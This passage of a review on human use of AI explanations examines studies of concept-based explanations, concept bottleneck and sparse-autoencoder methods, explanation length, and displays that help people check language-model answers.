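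Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to find the common ideas themselves. This is closer to learning from prototypes than to reading a concept-based explanation.

The reported percentages correspond to 12 puzzles in each test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

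| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In total, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle on this concept, one grandmaster made the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then withdrew it to the same square, an idea the grandmaster called clever. This grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and in two of four afterwards.

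Another concept involved gaining space while having fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably didn't learn the concept, and suggest that more examples might be needed.

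All four players improved, but if the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse on the second test, this would still happen by chance one time in 16. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. They could have checked this by giving some players the two sets in the opposite order.

Even if the improvement was real, the players may have learned something more general than the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might realise that the natural-looking move is often not the solution, and look for a stranger one. Comparing the players with a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would show how much of the improvement comes from this. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the machine student but describe no such group for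 the people.

The scoring counts only AlphaZero's move as correct, which may have made the scores too low, because after the teaching the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes but played another. The study is best read as showing that very strong players can understand some of AlphaZero's plans and find similar moves in new positions. It can't show how much the selected concepts contributed, or whether the players kept anything they could use in their own games.

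### How an explanation can teach a wrong rule

If people can learn from explanations, they can also learn false rules from wrong ones. In this setting, the misinformation effect is the drop in a person's later unaided performance caused by believing a wrong explanation. Unlike wrong advice about a single decision, a wrong rule affects every later decision in which the person uses it.

An explanation can do harm even when the label is right. Suppose a model correctly identifies a Marsh Wren, but its explanation gives the brown back as the distinguishing mark. House Wrens have brown backs too. A beginner who confirms the label in a field guide will probably trust the explanation more, and then mistake the next House Wren for a Marsh Wren. If the label had been wrong, checking the field guide might have revealed the problem.

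People can also learn a bad rule from a faithful explanation. If the classifier recognises House Wrens by garden fences, a learner who adopts this rule may do well on a post-test with photos from the same collection and badly in a wood. The post-test can reveal this only if it uses new photos from places where the accidental pattern no longer holds.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving one group correct labels with wrong explanations and another group only the correct labels, then testing both without help. The condition with random regions in Wang and Vasconcelos's experiment comes close, because learners didn't know that the highlighting was meaningless. They scored 17 points lower than those who saw the whole photo, but the darkened background could account for the difference.

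In Das and colleagues' Connect 4 study, the model that chose the concepts was wrong in roughly one in eight test cases. People who read its explanations still improved almost as much as those who read concepts chosen by the expert rules. A few wrong explanations may therefore do little harm if the rest are right and players can see whether a move worked. A beginner studying a photo alone doesn't get that feedback.

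Showing people only an explanation taught them the most about food, but it may also be the riskiest approach when explanations are wrong. People have to use the explanation to reach their own answer, and the effort that helps them remember a true fact could equally help them remember a false one. They may not notice the mistake, since the game players believed they had improved whether or not their scores had risen.

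## How many concepts a person can use

Longer explanations take more effort to check and learn from. Developers have mostly set the number of concepts a method uses according to which concept labels were available. The original bird CBM uses 112 concepts, one method for splitting a scene classifier's scores into contributions from concepts uses 660, and Network Dissection picks names for neurons from all 1,197 concepts in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people could handle and recommended keeping explanations to 32 or fewer.

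The size of a method's vocabulary can differ from the length of one explanation. Network Dissection has a vocabulary of 1,197 concepts but gives each neuron a single name. In the bird CBM, however, every concept can have a weight for every species, so a full explanation of one label can have 112 entries.

### Ticking 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants looked at photos of scenes such as homes, hotels, shops and streets. For each photo, they judged whether each concept on a list was present. Their answers set the scores of four scene classes, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. One group saw ten example photos for each class instead of the concepts.

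| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Photos per participant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Median time per photo | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Time per concept | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | – |
| Concepts in the photo that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy in predicting the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

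For the three concept groups, the last row shows how often the class with the highest score, calculated from participants' marks, was the model's class. These figures do not depend on which class participants finally chose. Guessing among the four classes would give 25%. Marking every concept correctly would give 100%, because the researchers used only photos for which the correct marks lead to the model's class.

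The times fit a pattern of about 8 seconds per photo plus 1.2 seconds per concept. Longer lists spread the same 8 seconds over more concepts, so the falling time per concept doesn't mean that people rushed through them. At this rate, a list of 112 concepts would take nearly two and a half minutes per photo, and one of 1,197 about 24 minutes, though these estimates go far beyond what the study measured.

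People recognised a smaller share of the concepts when the list was longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that long lists are hard to use, but the longer lists may also have contained harder concepts. The researchers shortened a list by increasing the penalty on its weights, which tends to keep the concepts that best predict the model's output. If this keeps "bed" and removes "screen door", the concepts on the longer list are harder to recognise on average. Asking every group about the same eight concepts, and adding extra ones for some groups, would have separated the effect of length from that of difficulty. The measure also ignores concepts ticked wrongly, so a person who ticked everything would have scored 100%.

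One possible reason accuracy stayed level while recognition fell is that a longer list gives people more chances to notice something useful. As an invented example, if a photo shows 4 of the 8 concepts on the short list and 10 of the 32 on the long one, then at the recognition rates in the table, people would find about three concepts with the short list and about six with the long one.

### The evidence for a limit of 32

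The recommended limit is based mainly on what participants said they wanted. In the second part of the study, they saw bar charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model's output, and chose the explanation they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for four. Few people wanted more than 32, but nearly three-quarters chose 16 or fewer, so the same answers could support a lower limit.

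Participants' answers also depend on the charts they saw. One participant chose 16 concepts because longer explanations matched the model only slightly more often. If the charts had shown a large improvement at 64, more people might have accepted that many. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a model may accept longer explanations than other users.

Accuracy with 32 concepts was only 1.2 points lower than with 8, so the results don't show a threshold at 32. If the reported spread is between participants, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Nobody did the task with 64 concepts, so there is no measurement beyond the supposed limit. Participants also had to judge every concept, whereas someone using an explanation in practice can look at only the few with the largest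 weights.

The researchers gave the 32-concept group five photos instead of ten because the full set made the study "too long and overwhelming". Each participant in that group therefore made 160 judgements, the same number as participants with 16 concepts and ten photos. As a result, the study did not test what happens when people work through long lists for longer.

Some later work treats the numbers as more certain than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 concepts as a "strict upper bound" and notes that accuracy was highest with 8. It then presents it as an advantage of its own method that most of the explanations have 8 concepts or fewer. Short explanations do save time, but the claim that 8 is best for accuracy rests on the 1.2-point difference.

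### Working memory and longer explanations

A common argument for short lists of concepts is that people can hold only a limited number of items in working memory, the information a person keeps in mind while using it. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) makes this argument. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, trace the limit to George Miller's 1956 estimate of about seven items. They add that an item can be a chunk made of several smaller pieces. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one recognizes three American agencies, the CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, an experienced birder may remember a dark crown and a white eyebrow as one face pattern, while a beginner has to remember them separately.

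Miller's estimate doesn't directly set a maximum length for a list on a screen. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study could judge a concept, tick it and forget it, because the computer calculated the score. Working memory should matter more to someone who has to add up the weights mentally, or who wants to remember the marks to use outdoors without the app.

Lage and colleagues measured the effect of explanation length directly, though with if-then rules instead of weighted concepts. They invented a program that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that a sleepy alien should get grains or vegetables on rainy days. Participants worked out what the program would recommend, checked a recommendation against the rules, or judged whether changing one fact would alter the recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people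 but analyzed data from only 367, mainly because they excluded those who failed the practice questions.

Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a particular combination of weather and mood, added about six seconds. Neither reliably changed accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) similarly reports that complexity made people slower and less satisfied but affected their accuracy much less.

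Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly found that longer lists took more time but left accuracy almost unchanged. Lage and colleagues suggest that they saw this pattern partly because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. Most people who struggled with the rules had also dropped out at the practice stage. Outside an experiment, someone with many cases to review may check less of a long list. Even with only six concepts, participants in the study by Bogani and colleagues left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

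More detail can help or harm in ways that measures of time and accuracy miss. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how it worked. They also cite a study of clinical decisions in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much.

### Apartment prices with two or eight weights

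The numbers beside its entries can make even a short list hard to use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. The model used all eight facts for some participants and only two for others, and only some participants could see its weights. In nearly every case, all groups saw the same model price for a given apartment.

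Such a model, when its weights are visible, resembles a concept-based explanation because it adds up weighted properties that people have names for. But its inputs, such as the number of bathrooms, are known, whereas a CBM has to predict its concepts, such as whether a bird has a striped chest, and may be wrong.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's weights were best at predicting its output, which supports the idea that short explanations are easier to follow. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. But predicting the model well did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, those who saw two weights followed the model's prices no more closely than those who saw an eight-fact model without its weights, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

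Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people would notice a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In a third, everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared.

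In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. As before, people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who didn't, but there was no reliable difference between the groups when the warning was shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably caused information overload, which kept people from noticing the unusual combination.

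That explanation is plausible, but everyone in the fourth experiment saw a model with only two facts, so if its weights overloaded people, the length of the list was not the reason. Seeing how the model reached the price might also have made it more convincing. The warning could have helped then too, because it told people to take the unusual layout into account. Whichever explanation is right, visible weights made an error harder to correct even with a short list. The researchers suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, alerting users to unusual cases, or having people make their own estimate first, although estimating first did not help people learn in the food experiments.

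### What a shorter list leaves out

The easiest way to shorten an explanation is to show only its largest entries. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, tested whether such a list still accounts for the label. They deleted all but the five largest weights for each species in three existing bird CBMs, which changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the models' predictions. In these models, the concepts that a top-five list would omit often decide the label.

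This can happen even if each omitted concept contributes very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five largest contributions add up to 3.0 points for species A and 2.5 for species B. The other 107 concepts together lower A's score by 0.6 and raise B's by 0.4. The model then predicts B, by 2.9 points to 2.4, although the contributions shown favour A. A user could check all five entries for both species without finding out why the model predicted B.

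But explanations with more concepts are not always more faithful. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tested methods that discover concepts automatically. Only two became steadily more faithful as the number of concepts grew, and their improvement levelled off. Four others improved only marginally or got worse on at least one measure. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) varied the number of concepts in a text classifier from 10 to 50 and found little effect on its performance. Above 20, the concepts became less meaningful and harder to tell apart. Developers can use tests like these to find the point after which more concepts make an explanation longer without improving it.

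### Training a model to use few concepts

Srivastava and colleagues recommend shortening the calculation itself, so that a short explanation has nothing to leave out. The researchers start with a penalty on the label predictor's weights so strong that almost none survive, relax it until the model has about as many as they want, and delete the smallest ones to reach the exact number. They measure the result by the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

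NEC = number of non-zero weights / number of classes

A model with 200 species and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues chose 5 as their main setting because they expected that users could easily inspect that many concepts. At this setting, keeping only the five largest weights for each species changed 0.12% of their own model's predictions. The model was 75.8% accurate on CUB, and allowing up to 30 concepts per species made almost no difference on average.

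A low NEC can also reduce leakage. Srivastava and colleagues proved that the linearity problem described by Tapli and colleagues arises even with completely random concepts. With 512 features, using 128 random concepts cuts the upper limit on the expected error in copying an ordinary classifier by a quarter, and using 512 cuts it to zero. Limiting the predictor to a few concepts per class leaves much less room for this copying, but still leaves some. On CUB, a model with random concepts and an NEC of 5 was 68.9% accurate, compared with 53.5% for an existing CBM with real concepts and the same NEC.

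De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found a more specific problem with Srivastava and colleagues' model. Its training procedure labelled each concept only in photos of the species to which a language model had assigned it. If the procedure labels "striped chest" only in photos of one sparrow species, learning to detect the concept is nearly the same as learning to recognise that species. When the researchers replaced the concepts with random words, the model came close to an ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Such short explanations are easy to read but give the user almost no information. Once they labelled each concept in photos of every species, accuracy fell, and the model was again less accurate when it used fewer concepts.

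### Choosing concepts for each picture

NEC also limits the vocabulary of the whole model. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues point out that a class can be too varied for so few concepts. A peeled pineapple and a pineapple growing in a field belong to the same class but look very different. A model may need many concepts to cover both, even though it needs only a few for any one picture.

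They therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts concepts separately for each picture. A concept's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. The NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up a chosen share of the total, usually 95%, averaged over pictures and classes. Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 10. The four largest make up 9.6, or 96%, so the count is four, although seven weights are in use.

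De Santis and colleagues built a model whose concepts come from patterns that an ordinary network has already learned, with a language model supplying the names. They compared it with that ordinary network at an NCC of 5:

| Task | Ordinary network | About five concepts per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |

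Keeping the explanation short thus lowered accuracy by three to seven percentage points. Five concepts is also an average, so some pictures need more. And when two classes have nearly equal scores, the remaining 5% of contributions can determine which one scores higher. Users are most likely to need the explanation in these close cases.

Selecting concepts for each picture can also remove many false entries. *Clarity* (2026) compares two models on a photo of chaparral, a dry shrubland, that contains 13 labelled concepts. One model selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and the other selected 54, 11 of them correct. Checking the 34 extra entries would take about 40 seconds at the pace of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants.

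*ConSim* (2025) applies a simpler rule to models with up to 500 concepts. It shows only concepts whose importance is above a threshold, and sorts them into four levels of importance instead of giving exact numbers. However, its tests used language models in place of people, and according to the paper, such tests cannot replace studies with real users.

Another way to shorten a list is to group several concepts into a chunk with one name, but this may slow people down. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a combination of conditions had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time. The names were new to them, so they had to find each definition and apply it. A birder who already knows a face pattern by name might well be faster. A plain heading such as "wing" might also help, because it sorts the marks without introducing anything to learn.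 Lage and colleagues did not test either idea.

### Sliders, bars and crowded displays

Users can also choose how much to see. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up heatmap, concept and prototype explanations of a bird classifier. Each type came in a fixed version and three interactive ones. The first interactive version had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation by importance. The second showed the name or position of a body part when the user pointed at it, and the third let users edit the bird and watch the prediction and explanation change. The concept versions used bars instead of numbers because Merlin's users had complained about numbers.

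Twelve participants said that the slider made the explanations less overwhelming. Some started with everything and removed parts, while others started with little and added more. But participants rated the slider version as containing more information than the fixed one, and their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ reliably between versions. The slider seems to have made the explanations more comfortable to use, but the study doesn't show that it helped anyone use them better. Participants had about two minutes with each explanation, and all of them had ties to universities or research.

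The pointing version also added information, but 18 participants liked it, and one said it didn't feel like more. The editable bird, however, overwhelmed 12 people. It had six body parts with two options each, making 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change several things on the screen at once. In 61 of 72 trials, people coped by usually changing one part at a time and restoring it before trying the next. Twenty participants still found this version useful for understanding the model's reasoning. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time.

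The fixed concept explanations confused 16 participants, even with bars in place of the numbers. Some didn't understand why the names of absent concepts were crossed out. A short note about the crossed-out names might have solved this problem, but removing concepts from the list would not have.

Extra information can even reduce the effort a task takes. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used a standard questionnaire to measure the workload of people working with a program that searches for good settings by trial and error. Average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100 when the program gave explanations in the form of rules. Practice may account for some of this drop if participants always worked without explanations first. But the result fits the idea that an explanation can save people effort when it gives them information they would otherwise have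 to work out.

Concepts hidden by a slider still count towards the label, whereas a sparse label predictor doesn't use the concepts it leaves out. Someone who reduces a 112-concept explanation to five entries may therefore see five that point to a different species from the one the model predicted. An extra bar for the sum of all hidden concepts, like the one in Srivastava and colleagues' diagrams, would show users when the visible five are not enough to explain the prediction.

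## Concepts and claims in the output of language models

An explanation of a bird classifier's prediction has to account for a single choice among 200 labels. A language model instead builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, picks one and adds it to the text. An answer of 300 tokens is therefore the result of 300 predictions, and nobody can list the possible answers beforehand.

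Some explanations of a language model's output name concepts that were active inside the model while it produced the text. Others divide the text into claims, facts or steps that a reader can check one at a time. An internal concept may show why the model produced a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true. A reader can check a step in a written solution with a calculator, even though the step may not describe how the model reached the answer.

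### Language models with a layer of named concepts

The concept bottleneck carries over easily to language models that classify text, because the output is still a label. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such classifiers without human concept labels. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and got 248 for sorting Yelp reviews into positive and negative. A smaller model then measured how similar each text was to each concept, much as CLIP does for photos and phrases, and they used the similarity as the concept's training value. Asking a language model whether each concept applies to each text would have taken too long, because one of their datasets, with 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, would have required about 267 million questions.

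The researchers then corrected these values by setting a concept to zero in every text whose class differed from the one ChatGPT had suggested it for. If "amazing flavors" was on the list for positive reviews, it counted as absent from every negative review, even one that praised the food. The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. On Yelp, accuracy reached 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same task. But the correction also adds information about the class to the concept values, the flaw that De Santis and colleagues found in Srivastava and colleagues' bird model, so some of the gain may come from leakage.

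One Yelp customer loved the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model labelled the review negative. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the calculation, "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" dominated and the label changed to positive. Across the test set, removing this concept turned 2,726 negative labels positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did complain about high prices. Some of the other 564 may be that second model's mistakes, but the "overpriced" value may also have responded to complaints in general.

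Online workers rated how well the concepts' names fitted the texts that activated them most, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a model based on two earlier designs. When workers compared the two models' explanations of the same text, they preferred the new model's 50% of the time and the other's 29%. Sun and colleagues call both tasks tests of faithfulness, but only the ratings give evidence about it, because they compare a concept's name with the texts that activate its unit. Nobody in the study had to find a wrong label or classify texts on their own afterwards.

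For text generation, Sun and colleagues used each dataset's labels as the concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. Four concept scores cannot determine the next word, so the model also has a layer of unnamed units, and each token's score is a weighted sum of the concepts and these units. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes the model as a hybrid because it combines the two. To stop the model from relying on the unnamed units alone, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess the concept from those units, while training the units to make the classifier rate every concept equally likely.

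The researchers tested the result by setting one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then letting the model write without a prompt. According to a separate classifier, 85% of the news texts were on the chosen topic, compared with 52% without the extra training. The figures were 76% and 21% for a dataset with 14 topics. The texts became somewhat less natural. On Yelp, perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds a text, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model. The researchers consider this small, since text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

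Users can control the topic, but they learn little about any particular sentence. If the model writes that a team won 3–1, the concept "sport" explains the topic, but the score presumably comes from the unnamed units, so the explanation doesn't help a reader check it.

A larger vocabulary of concepts could account for more of each sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a concept bottleneck language model with over 100,000 concepts, a number its developers hope to raise to millions. It also mentions PRISM, an alternative that forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. With 32 concepts, people took 46 seconds per photo. Nobody could read 100,000, so a reader would need a short selection for each passage.

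### From activations to a few named features

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, to explain a language model that is already trained. FaCT placed an SAE inside an image classifier, but a language model usually runs unchanged while the SAE analyses a copy of its activations. The model's own units are hard to name because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable if its value corresponds to the presence or absence of a single concept.

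The encoder turns the activations x into the features z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The two W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, without using concept labels. The idea is that a collection of texts covers many concepts but each text contains only a few, so a network that can use only a few features at a time tends to give each feature a distinct meaning.

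Peng and colleagues describe an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues. Prompted for a rhyming couplet, a language model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues examined the activations at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the second. They used a tool that is closely related to an SAE and works on the same principle.

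In this invented example, the layer has three activations with the values (4, 3, 1), the constants are zero, the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature, and K is 2.

| Feature | Direction | Value | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words rhyming with "it" | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Rabbit | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| End of a line | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Arabic text | (−1, 0, 0) | −4 | 0 |

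Each value comes from multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The decoder then adds 4 × (1, 0, 0) and 3 × (0, 1, 0) to get (4, 3, 0). This differs from the original by 1 in the last place, so the short description loses some information. A reader would see only the two names, "words rhyming with 'it'" and "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues did find these two features active at that point, which suggests that the network had a rhyme ready before it produced the words leading up to it. When they intervened on the network in further experiments, the results supported this.

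The SAE does not name its features. To name one, researchers usually give another language model some texts in which the feature has a high value and some in which it has a low one, and ask what the first group has in common. To test the name, they have a language model mark which texts in a sample contain the named concept, then compare the marks with the feature's actual values. If a feature named "rabbit" were also active for hamsters and horses, the marks and values would often disagree, and the name would get a low score. The feature needs to be specific to rabbits here, because a feature for animals in general would not show that the rhyme was ready.

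*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another way to name a feature, by listing the words whose scores its direction raises most. The two methods can give different names, since a feature might respond to lines ending in "it" but raise the score of "rabbit". Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue that names based on observed behaviour are superficial and slow to produce. They instead insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. The method also worked on features it had not been trained on, including features from other language models once they added a small adapter.

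A good score for a feature's name shows only that the name predicts when the feature is active. To find out whether the feature influenced the answer, researchers have to change its value and see whether the text changes. The features that influence an answer can be unexpected. When a model added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one feature for a units digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50, which together give 95. A written solution that adds the columns and carries the one would be correct but would not describe how the model reached 95.

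### Discovering concepts and looking for known ones

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, because an SAE does not need a list of concepts chosen in advance. A concept is unknown in this sense if a researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts which headlines people click on.

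Movva and colleagues ran headlines through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), selected the features that predicted readers' engagement and had a language model name them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The same approach, applied to data on which chatbot responses people prefer, showed that people often preferred toxic responses, which a list of concepts drawn up in advance might well have left out.

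Unreliable features do limited harm when researchers use them to generate hypotheses, because researchers can test the hypotheses without them. For example, if a feature leads a researcher to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and count the clicks.

The results are weaker when the concept is known from the start. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform those that used the language model's own activations. In tests by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting and further training were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a given concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability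 team responded to such findings by giving SAEs lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that rebuilding the activations loses information, as in the example that lost a 1, which gives a classifier less information to use. They accept that newer results with known concepts are more favourable. They acknowledge that people who think the most important problems, such as making a model flatter its users less, involve known concepts may see little reason to invest in SAEs.

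The distinction matters when people read a list of features as an explanation. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model's advice on a loan depended on the applicant's age. Age is a known concept, so the bank should change the age in the application and run the model again. The lack of an "age" feature on the list would be weak evidence that age had no effect, because a feature can stay inactive even when the text contains its concept.

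The evidence that Peng and colleagues review includes no experiment in which people used SAE features to catch a model's errors or learn a skill. The closest evidence is the raters' opinion of the hypotheses. So far, researchers can only assume that the features would help an ordinary reader.

### Dividing an answer into claims

A reader who mainly wants to know whether an answer is true can split it into claims and check each one. For example, the invented sentence "The Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow, lives in reed beds and weighs 40 grams" contains three claims. A reader with a field guide could confirm the first two and find that the weight is far too high. Someone who judges the sentence as a whole may believe the false claim because the other two are true.

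Splitting an answer into claims works only if the reader checks each claim against something reliable, instead of letting a model judge them all. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 16 people in each condition judged 20 claims each. People were more accurate with either retrieved texts or a language model's explanations than with no help, and the explanations saved time. But when the explanation was wrong, people did significantly worse than those who had no help. Current models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, but the risk remains.

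An answer can also be wrong even if every claim in it is true, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the claims or the answer leaves out an important fact. Similarly, the phishing emails could have six correct concepts and a wrong label.

### Highlighted facts

Checking an answer is easier when the question contains everything the reader needs, as in a word problem or a question about a passage. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) links the answer to facts in the question. HoT stands for highlighted chain of thought, and a chain of thought is the series of steps a language model writes before its final answer. The prompt contains eight worked examples in which tags mark the key facts. The model first repeats the question, tagging the facts it selects, then writes its steps with matching tags. The screen shows each matching pair in the same colour.

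The researchers tested the highlights on 63 students, who each judged whether ten answers were right. The answers came from a pool of 120, half of which were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them. Everyone had two minutes per question.

| | With highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
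| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |

Students who saw highlights were faster and accepted more of the right answers, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% for students who saw plain text. If the two groups were about equal in size and the reported spread is the variation between students, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, while the increase in wrong answers accepted is less likely to be.

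The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a judgment of "incorrect". The plain-text group was slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones.

Some of the mistakes students accepted show how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". In another, a man with 90 yen wanted to hold a festival costing 420 yen, and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The highlighted facts were correct, and the model correctly calculated the club's share as 84 yen, but it did not subtract that share and answered 330 instead of 246. Highlights show where a number came from, but not whether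 the model used all the facts or combined them properly.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because in practice models are right more often than wrong. They estimate people's accuracy as

P = M × H_right + (1 − M) × H_wrong

where M is the share of the model's answers that are right, and the two H's are people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, this gives 0.9 × 84.5 + 0.1 × 54.8 = 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. The two displays break even when the model is right about 75% of the time.

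The formula is correct but is the wrong measure for someone who wants to catch errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%, which is better than either display. Out of 100 answers, ten would be wrong, and people would accept between four and five of them with highlights but about three without. Whether accepting right answers faster justifies missing more errors depends on how serious a missed error is. The researchers warn against treating highlights as proof in medicine, law or finance.

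### Interactive displays of reasoning steps

A display can also show the reasoning one step at a time. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays of the same solutions. The first showed the written steps in turn, the second rewrote them as lines of simple program code with the current value of each variable, and the third drew them as a graph with arrows from each number to the results that depend on it. All three had buttons for moving through the solution, a summary of the problem and a fixed colour for each variable.

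The researchers randomly assigned students at two American universities to a display and analysed data from 125 of them. Each student judged ten solutions to school maths problems and named the faulty step in any solution they considered wrong. Nine of the ten were wrong. The errors came from an existing dataset whose creators had inserted them deliberately. Each of the nine solutions had a different type of error, such as a slip in arithmetic, a missing step or a wrong unit.

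| | Plain text | Steps in turn | Program code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
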